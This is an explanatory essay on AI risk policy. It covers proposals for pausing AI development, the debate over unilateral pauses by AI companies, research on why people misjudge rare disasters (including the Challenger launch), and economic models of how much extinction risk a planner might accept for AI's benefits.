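In a report, the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, considers governments that would accept a pause if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating within a reasonable time. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes the group's proposal. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train more powerful models. Over time, chips that can run approved models but are of no practical use for training new frontier models would replace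 most or all of the existing stock. The group concludes that a pause of at least ten years would be feasible on these terms. Catching cheats would matter less, because a government that secretly wanted to resume training would lack the equipment, even if it stole the new chips.

A much simpler idea relies on release dates, which anyone can check. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a forum post that borrows from the phased limits of arms control, proposes a minimum gap between one company's frontier releases. The gap might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. But outsiders can't tell from release dates what models a company trains and uses internally, so companies could follow the schedule and still race.

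The 2013 model suggests that if inspectors tell each side how capable the other's technology is, and the agreement later collapses, the race that follows may be more dangerous. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting whether a developer has stopped without disclosing how far it had got.

### The dispute over unilateral pauses

In November 2026, writers on AI safety argued over whether a company should stop before any agreement exists. The dispute began with Alexander's essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and he defines it as the belief that the only ethical course is to stop alone, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, 2026). Under SURA, companies that worry about AI should stop regardless of what their competitors do, and their employees,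 including safety staff, should quit.

Alexander would prefer a global pause but does not expect to get one. By Mowshowitz's account, he believes that a large share of the good outcomes come from worlds without one. In those worlds it matters a lot who is ahead. Decker (2026) agrees with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that precautions such as closer monitoring, or a delay when something looks dangerous, take money and time that a company can spare only if it has a lead. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risk. Alexander's fallback is for the most safety-minded companies to build a lead, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use the lead to make one system safe.

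The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a leading company that announces it will stop training frontier models, and perhaps also stop smaller experiments aimed at making models more capable. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If others do not follow, it resumes training.

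The two-developer example shows why that last condition matters. If the first developer stops unconditionally, its rival can go fast and expect at least 62. If the first developer will resume unless the rival joins the pause, the rival has to choose between 47 from joining and about 20 from racing. The condition also reduces the first developer's loss if the rival doesn't join. Staying careful for good against a fast rival would give the first developer 8 instead of 20, so it would need a 31% chance that the rival would follow. If it could resume early enough to lose only 3, a 10% chance would be enough.

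These calculations assume the rival can see that the pause is real and believes the company would end it. A comment on the 2023 forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* objects that a unilateral halt is not credible without assurances and gives the least responsible developers an advantage. Irving's version limits that advantage but does not by itself provide the assurances.

Alexander thinks it is easier to get companies to promise to pause only if others do too. Irving disagrees, because a company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies tend not to do. Under Irving's own plan, a company pauses first and later judges whether its pause has influenced anyone. That judgment is also uncertain, but the uncertainty does not keep the company from pausing.

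Irving and Alexander disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Irving's pause includes a plan for what to do if the race continues, so it falls outside Alexander's definition of SURA. In a later reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. They still disagree about how likely rivals are to follow a company that stops first, and how much of its lead that company would lose by stopping to see whether they do.

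In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to the fallback itself, arguing that in practice it amounts to an open bid for dominance, since both start from the belief that "we are the good guys". The earlier example of the safer developer supports part of this criticism. If two companies each put their own risk at 5% and their rival's at 20%, each will conclude that its staying in the race makes the world safer, and at least one will be wrong.

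## Why rare disasters are underestimated

A company that wrongly believes it is safer than its rivals may have made an honest mistake. Even a developer that had no rivals and paid for all the damage it caused could read too much into a good safety record or trust a calculation too much. People also exaggerate remote dangers.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each use of a technology carries the same chance p of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

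(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a harm that has not occurred in n uses could still have a risk as high as about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in more than 30 operations. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, points out that a hundred safe uses rule out only risks above about 3%, and a thousand rule out only those above 0.3%. Ruling out a risk of one in a million would take three million safe uses.

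People tend to trust short records more than this arithmetic justifies. Psychologists call one form of this mistake sample size neglect, which *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?* (Bishop, Thompson and Parker, 2022) defines as underestimating how much the variability of an average depends on sample size. A technology with a 5% risk of an accident per launch would still have a perfect record after thirty launches about one time in five. The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same, so a record from small or early versions is weak evidence about the risk of a larger or more capable one.

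But an upper bound is higher than a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything known about the event, and warns that a cautious bound can backfire when used in a later calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose ten parts of a machine each pass 100 tests, giving each part an upper bound of 3%. Adding the ten bounds suggests that the machine could fail 30% of the time, but 1,000 passes in a row would be almost impossible if every part failed 3% of the time. Taken together, the tests put the bound for the whole machine at about 3%.

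Extinction poses a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on past frequencies therefore systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy all observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* denies that there is any such bias.

The disagreement is about whether past survival is evidence that the risk of extinction is low. Suppose the risk per century is either 1% or 50%, and people have survived ten centuries. The chance of surviving that long is 90% at the lower risk and 0.1% at the higher one, so survival seems to favor the lower risk by about 900 to 1. But only survivors can ask the question, whichever risk is the true one. If their survival has to be taken as given, the ten centuries are no evidence at all. The dispute matters less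 for a new technology, because a few safe years are only weak evidence of low risk even if survival does count.

### Experiments on judging rare events

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. A disaster that has never happened offers no examples, so people who judge this way would underestimate how likely it is.

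In one of their tests, people were asked whether certain letters appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. People tend to say the first, because words are easier to think of by their opening letter, but the letters tested were more common in third place. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports a successful replication with about 2,900 people and a medium effect of half a standard deviation.

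The evidence for a related finding is weaker. In "ease of retrieval" experiments, people recall either a few or many examples of something, and those who struggle to recall many are expected to conclude that it is rare. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, can fully explain 200 such significant findings. The only replication registered in advance was consistent with this argument.

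In the classic 1978 study of availability and danger, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how many people died per year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate deaths from undramatic ones, such as diabetes. Newspapers seemed to be responsible, since they reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, although homicide killed 23% fewer people.

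*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalyzed these data along with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland, covering 204 people in all. The media exaggerated dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American respondents did. The combined data favored the hypothesis of no difference between dramatic and quiet causes by about 7 to 1. Deaths among respondents' acquaintances predicted their answers much better than media coverage did. Pachur studied only familiar causes of death, but if people judge unfamiliar dangers the same way, they may underrate a catastrophe that has not yet killed anyone.

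People can also underweight a disaster by paying too little attention to its size, an error called scope neglect. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey that asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. Three randomly assigned groups of about 400 people read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The researchers excluded 29% of the responses, including refusals and implausibly large sums. Exxon, which was facing damage claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, funded the study, though one of the researchers later wrote that the company did not influence the design.

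Other studies have found more sensitivity to scope, but often not much. In *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017) reviewed 111 studies and found that people offered significantly more for a larger benefit in 46% of them. In 9 of the 21 studies that allowed a closer calculation, the elasticity was below 0.1, meaning that a benefit ten times larger raised the offer by less than 26%. At an elasticity of 0.1, a disaster a thousand times larger would get only about twice the weight. But these surveys are about paying for wildlife and scenery, and the answers may depend more on the satisfaction of giving than on a judgment about harm.

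Emotion may be part of the explanation. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) reports that people who value something by feeling respond to whether it is present but hardly to how much there is, while people who calculate respond more steadily to the amount. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* lists a replication of one of the 2004 paper's experiments with a mixed outcome, in which the effect went in the predicted direction but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

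Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by what one wants to be true. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate over a real lawsuit and predict what the judge would award. When the students knew which side they were on before reading the file, the two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. Kraus (2015) confirmed in a preregistered replication that Americans overestimate social mobility, and more so when thinking of people like themselves. Neither experiment involved rare disasters. The evidence that wishful thinking lowers estimates of catastrophic risk comes mostly from real projects.

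### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets had let hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed with each other about the main engines. Those at the manufacturer put the chance of an engine causing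 a failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300.

The shuttle's 24 flights before its first loss ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight. The later record supports the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, the second in 2003. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights is about 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

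The shuttle's record before *Challenger* was also worse than it looked. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, in one case to a third of their radius. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a normal load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. NASA lowered its standards for the main engines in a similar way. Aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely.

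The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each time a shuttle came back safely with a damaged seal, engineers and managers widened their idea of acceptable damage, until they treated a warning sign as routine. In Vaughan's account, they mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. Feynman thought the managers might instead have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect NASA's funding, though he allowed that they might have believed their own figures.

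Important warnings are easier to recognize after an accident than before one, since every complex machine has faults that turn out to be harmless. Feynman judged a fault by whether anyone understood it. Nobody could explain why the erosion of the shuttle's O-rings varied from flight to flight, so nobody could say how bad it might get. He also found that standards did not have to slip, because the team that checked the shuttle's software still treated every error found in final testing as serious.

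### The unilateralist's curse

Errors that cancel out on average can still produce a bias toward action when any one of several groups can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe groups that all want the best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of whether a project would do good. If the project is in fact harmful and each of N groups has an independent chance p of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

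1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five groups each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a technology safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 67%. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, much as the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize. In 1859, for example, many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin released some because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

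If the five groups agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance of going ahead wrongly would fall from 67% to about 6%. Groups that cannot communicate can instead demand stronger evidence before acting, because a group that is alone in favor has reason to doubt its own estimate. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore stresses that the curse does not affect every kind of decision-maker. The 67% figure also assumes that the groups' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed study, they would all approve the project or all reject it, and the chance would be 20%.

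Vetoes can block good projects by the same arithmetic. If any of five groups can veto a beneficial technology and each has a 20% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one does is again 67%. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress has come from people who defied their peers, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further in defending unilateral action. The case for it is weakest when the possible harm is irreversible, because a group can propose a rejected project again but cannot undo a catastrophe.

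### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Where there is no useful record, experts have to calculate the risk from theory, as physicists did when they asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

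P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. In general, the risk can't be smaller than the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. It can be smaller than the chance of a flaw alone, though people sometimes say otherwise, because most mistakes do not conceal a disaster.

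Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all checked as closely as the best ones do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual explosion was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

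When a calculated risk is very small, the chance of an error in the argument behind it can be much larger. One safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, put the risk of creating a particle that could destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability as small as 10⁻⁴⁰. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of an even smaller one for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, although physicists published no figure.

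The hardest term to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw removes a reason to think a project is safe but does not make the project dangerous, so the estimate depends on how plausible the disaster was without the argument. The safety argument for the Brookhaven collider was flawed because it relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, and did not account for the fact that nobody would be around to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. Their upper limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier figure.

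Ord and colleagues recommend backing up a safety case with independent arguments, so that if one fails, the others may still hold. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider included two such arguments. The first was that any tiny black holes would evaporate. The second was that, if they did not, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

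### Overestimating danger

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed raises a very low estimate of risk but lowers a very high one, so forecasts of near-certain disaster deserve as much suspicion as assurances of near-perfect safety. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but they killed far fewer people than that, partly because new crop varieties raised harvests.

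The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong emotion leads people to think about how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, which he calls probability neglect. In one experiment he draws on, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss. To avoid losing $20, the typical person would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid an electric shock, the typical person would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. Probability neglect is the counterpart of scope neglect. Someone who reacts only to whether a disaster is possible will give too much weight to a tiny chance of a moderate harm and too little to a modest chance of an enormous one.

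Dread can also lead people to choose a greater danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. Paul Slovic found that people worry more about dangers that are involuntary, uncontrollable or able to kill many people at once. But they may know the expected number of deaths and still object more to some ways of dying than to others, so dread is not always a mistake about probability.

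Very large imagined harms can also lead to exaggeration. If any chance of extinction justified restraint, anyone could block any project by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that it does not apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny, but this reply depends on those estimates being sound. For trivial acts, Ord and colleagues argue instead that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, so it is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one.

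### Finding out which error prevails

Underestimates of risk are often easier to expose than overestimates. The loss of two shuttles was enough to discredit an estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight, but it would have taken about 1,400 flights without a loss to cast the same doubt on an estimate of 1 in 100. Pooling data from many projects makes overestimates easier to detect, and so does looking at evidence other than disasters.

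| Evidence from the field | Suggests underestimation | Suggests overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents compared with forecasts | More than predicted | Fewer than predicted over a long record |
| Near misses | More frequent or severe than the risk model allows | Rarer or milder than the model implies |
| Independent checks of risk estimates | Corrections mostly raise the risk | Corrections mostly lower it |
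| Places that skipped a precaution | The predicted harm occurs | The harm does not occur |

A warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If a place takes precautions and nothing happens, the forecast may have been exaggerated or the precautions may have worked. Comparing it with similar places that took no precautions can show which explanation is right.

When a disaster could happen only once, researchers have to test their risk model by checking whether smaller accidents occur as often as it predicts. But if a catastrophe could happen without smaller accidents first, the accident record is little help in estimating its risk, and the estimate has to depend on how well people understand the mechanism.

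## When accepting the risk can be rational

A decision-maker who knew the exact probability of a disaster, and counted everyone's losses in full, might still accept the risk for a large enough gain. Economists study this choice by imagining a planner who decides for everybody, has no rivals, and, unlike a developer with limited liability, cannot leave losses to others. The best-known recent models are about AI, because some experts expect it to bring both very fast growth and a chance of extinction.

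### Jones's rule

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that a society can switch on for T years. Each year of use raises consumption at rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once. People survive with probability e^(−δT), and survivors consume c = c₀e^(gT) every year from then on.

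Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, with zero for being dead. The planner chooses T to maximize

expected utility = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of use adds g × c to consumption. This is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The extra year also brings a chance δ of losing u(c). The planner should therefore continue as long as δ × u(c) is no larger than g × c × u′(c). Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) gives Jones's rule:

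continue while δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. The usual American estimates value a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner stops when the value of life reaches 10 / 1 = 10. The value of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

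If today's consumption counts as 1, the two cases work out as follows:

γ = 1: v(c) = 6 + ln c = 10, so c = e⁴ ≈ 55 and T = 4 / 0.1 = 40 years

γ = 2: v(c) = 7c − 1 = 10, so c = 11/7 ≈ 1.57 and T = ln(1.57) / 0.1 ≈ 4.5 years

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
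| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the planner never switches the AI on, because the stopping point is then 10 / 2 = 5 and the value of life is already 6. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and he chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

### Why the answer swings so far

When γ = 2, utility is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which has an upper limit of 7. A person today, with c = 1, has a utility of 6. A planner offered unlimited wealth for everyone would therefore be risking 6 to gain 1, and should refuse if the chance of extinction were above one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough increase in wealth can justify any risk short of certain extinction.

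Even one in seven overstates the acceptable risk, because people would get richer without the AI. In Jones's second model, the planner either adopts the AI permanently, at a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it and keeps 2% annual growth. At γ = 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% annual growth and up to 7.1% for immediate unlimited wealth.

Most estimates of γ are above 1, which favors the cautious answers. But researchers infer these estimates from choices such as how people spread their spending over time, and nobody has observed how much people value incomes 55 times higher.

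The planner accepts much more risk if AI also helps people live longer. Suppose it cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk for 10% growth then rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. This is because the ceiling on utility limits the benefit of extra wealth, while a person's second century counts as much as the first in the model. At a γ of 2 or more, the case for taking a large risk therefore has to include AI saving lives, not just making people richer.

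"The AI Dilemma" (Houlden, 2024), a forum post, extends Jones's first model by adding ordinary growth of 2% a year while the AI is off. In one case, this cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15. Houlden also lets the planner pause before switching the AI on so that researchers can make it safer. A six-month pause raises the value of the future by as much as 3.27% in some versions and lowers it by about 0.4% in others.

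Houlden originally found that a planner free to choose the length of the pause should often not pause at all. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had settled on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in cases he identifies. He left the old table in the post, so readers may still take it as evidence that pausing is seldom worthwhile.

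### The value of being alive

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much stricter limits with similar methods. "p(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction. They compare a world where the economy grows at 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over the main decisions and growth reaches up to 40%. With 30% growth and time discounting of 3% a year, their planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction if utility is logarithmic. The limit falls to 0.28% at a risk aversion of 1.5 (their text misprints it as 0.0028%) and to about 0.001% at 2.

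Much of the gap between these figures and Jones's comes from the value of life assumed in each model. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at bare subsistence. At a risk aversion of 1.5, their results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year. Using Jones's figure of 6 in the same calculation would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Raising the growth rate from 5% to 40% has a much smaller effect, increasing the acceptable risk only from 0.11% to 0.30%.

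Growiec and Prettner also model a danger that builds up as the economy grows. In that model, a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 rejects AI if the yearly risk would eventually rise above about 0.009%. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. This conclusion is more robust than their exact risk thresholds, because they find that even a planner with logarithmic utility would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

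### Paying for safety and growing out of danger

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) examines how much society should spend to make AI safer, rather than whether to use it. One danger he considers is that someone could use AI to design a virus that is ten times as lethal as Covid and causes no symptoms for three weeks.

His earlier figure of $10 million for a life shows why the answer could be large. At that value, cutting a person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to them, or two and a half years of consumption. Cutting it by a thousandth of a percentage point is worth $100, or $34 billion across 340 million Americans. But the right budget also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. A planner should keep spending only while another $34 billion cuts each person's risk by at least a thousandth of a percentage point.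 If nobody knows how to make the technology safer, even a great danger may justify little spending beyond research into how to do it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell have explored whether economic growth could make people safer. In a 2020 paper summarized in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", when people can already build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might raise the danger in the near term but still improve the odds of long-run survival by ending this period sooner.

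Suppose the perilous period lasts until incomes have quadrupled, and the risk of extinction during it is 0.2% a year. At 2% growth, the period lasts 69 years and the total risk is 13%. At 4% growth, it lasts 35 years and the total risk is 6.7%. If faster growth also doubled the yearly risk, the total would be 13% again. Faster growth therefore reduces the total risk only if it shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

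The argument also assumes that richer societies will spend what safety requires. Growiec and Prettner describe a 2025 paper by Aschenbrenner and Trammell in which the yearly risk rises with consumption and falls as people spend more of their output on protection. Humanity then survives in the long run only if the share of output consumed shrinks toward zero fast enough. Growiec and Prettner note that a failure to coordinate could prevent such spending. And if the danger comes from a single step, such as launching a new kind of AI, faster growth may only make that step happen sooner.

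In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-time risk of deploying AGI against the continuing risk of other disasters that a safe AGI could prevent. In the model, a planner should delay deployment as long as safety is improving proportionally faster than the background risk accumulates. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger, since a safer design could persuade such an actor to launch when it would otherwise have held back.

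### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom, a philosopher long known for his warnings about AI, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, where refusing the operation means dying of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could cure aging and most other causes of death. He thinks surgery is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which opponents often use, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe.

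His first calculation considers only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, they can expect to live another 40 years on average. If it succeeds, he assumes that everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

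(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%.

Almost all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33.3%. The calculation also includes only two options, launching now or never launching.

Bostrom then lets the planner wait while researchers reduce the risk. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (2.5%), m₁ the rate afterwards (0.07%) and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the danger, his formula tells the planner to launch once the risk has fallen to

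(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the planner launches once the risk falls to 18.6%. The wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and eight months if it starts at 20%. If the work removes half the remaining risk each year, the planner waits until the risk falls to 3.4%. The planner still launches at a risk of about 95% only if safety research makes little or no progress.

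Further changes move the answer in both directions:

- Time discounting of 3% a year lowers the now-or-never limit from 97% to about 44%, because most of the extra centuries are far away.
- If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit goes back up to about 72%.
- If people value each extra year somewhat less than the one before, the planner waits a little longer. Bostrom uses a mild risk aversion of 0.26, taken from health economics.

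In the most detailed models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, safety research speeds up once there is a finished system to test. In one case, the system is five years away and launching today would carry a 20% risk. The planner should then pause for about nine months once the system exists. If launching today would carry a 95% risk, the pause should last five years. When the planner does not know the risk but tests can reveal something about it, the launch date should depend on the results.

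Bostrom advises moving quickly toward the capability, then being ready to pause before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This advice depends on an assumed burst of safety progress, for which he offers a plausible explanation but no measurements. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

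### Time discounting and future generations

Discounting the future more heavily makes a planner accept more risk in some of these models and less in others. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction at a lower and a higher discount rate. Jones's rates are net of births, so the lower one can be negative.

| Model | Lower discount rate | Higher discount rate |
|---|---|---|
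| Jones, unlimited wealth, γ = 2 | 3.1% (at −0.45%) | 7.1% (at 1%) |
| Jones, unlimited wealth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 91% (at −0.45%) | 30% (at 1%) |
| Growiec and Prettner, logarithmic utility | 69% (at 1%) | 45% (at 3%) |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.22% (at 1%) | 0.28% (at 3%) |
| Bostrom, 1,400-year lives | 97% (at 0%) | 44% (at 3%) |

Discounting gives less weight to whatever comes later. When the benefit is mainly wealth and utility has a ceiling, ordinary growth would eventually provide most of the benefit AI offers, while extinction takes away the whole future. Heavier discounting therefore shrinks the loss more than the gain and makes the gamble more attractive. When the benefit is a longer life, or an income whose value keeps growing without limit, much of the gain comes late, so heavier discounting makes the gamble less attractive. In Jones's first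 model, the discount rate doesn't affect the decision because it scales the gain and the loss equally.

The discount rate matters even more when extinction comes later. With 30% growth and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner in Growiec and Prettner will accept AI that is certain to end humanity if the end is at least 613 years away at a discount rate of 1%, about 196 years at 3%, or about 118 years at 5%. A planner who did not discount at all would refuse at any date, because an endless future would be worth infinitely more than one that stops.

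Bostrom's models exclude future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that many living people care about people who will come after them, so counting only the living does not justify ignoring later generations. Several commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* agreed. One compared the approach to asking what someone should do if they did not want to die and did not care about killing others.

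Bostrom replied that he does not think this standard is right on its own, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live. But caring less about later generations is very different from not caring whether they exist. In earlier work that gave future people full weight, Bostrom showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

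The 91% in Jones's model comes from giving the future more weight, which seems to favor accepting the risk. Jones attributes this to later generations living longer too. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%. But this again assumes that the choice is now or never. If people could have the same long lives after another fifty years of safety research, later generations would lose nothing by the delay and would gain from the lower risk.

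Jones also points out that his planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same odds either way, but only extinction ends humanity's future. Someone who thinks extinction is worse should set a lower limit on acceptable risk than his models give.

### Consent

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient. He thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but he doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban.

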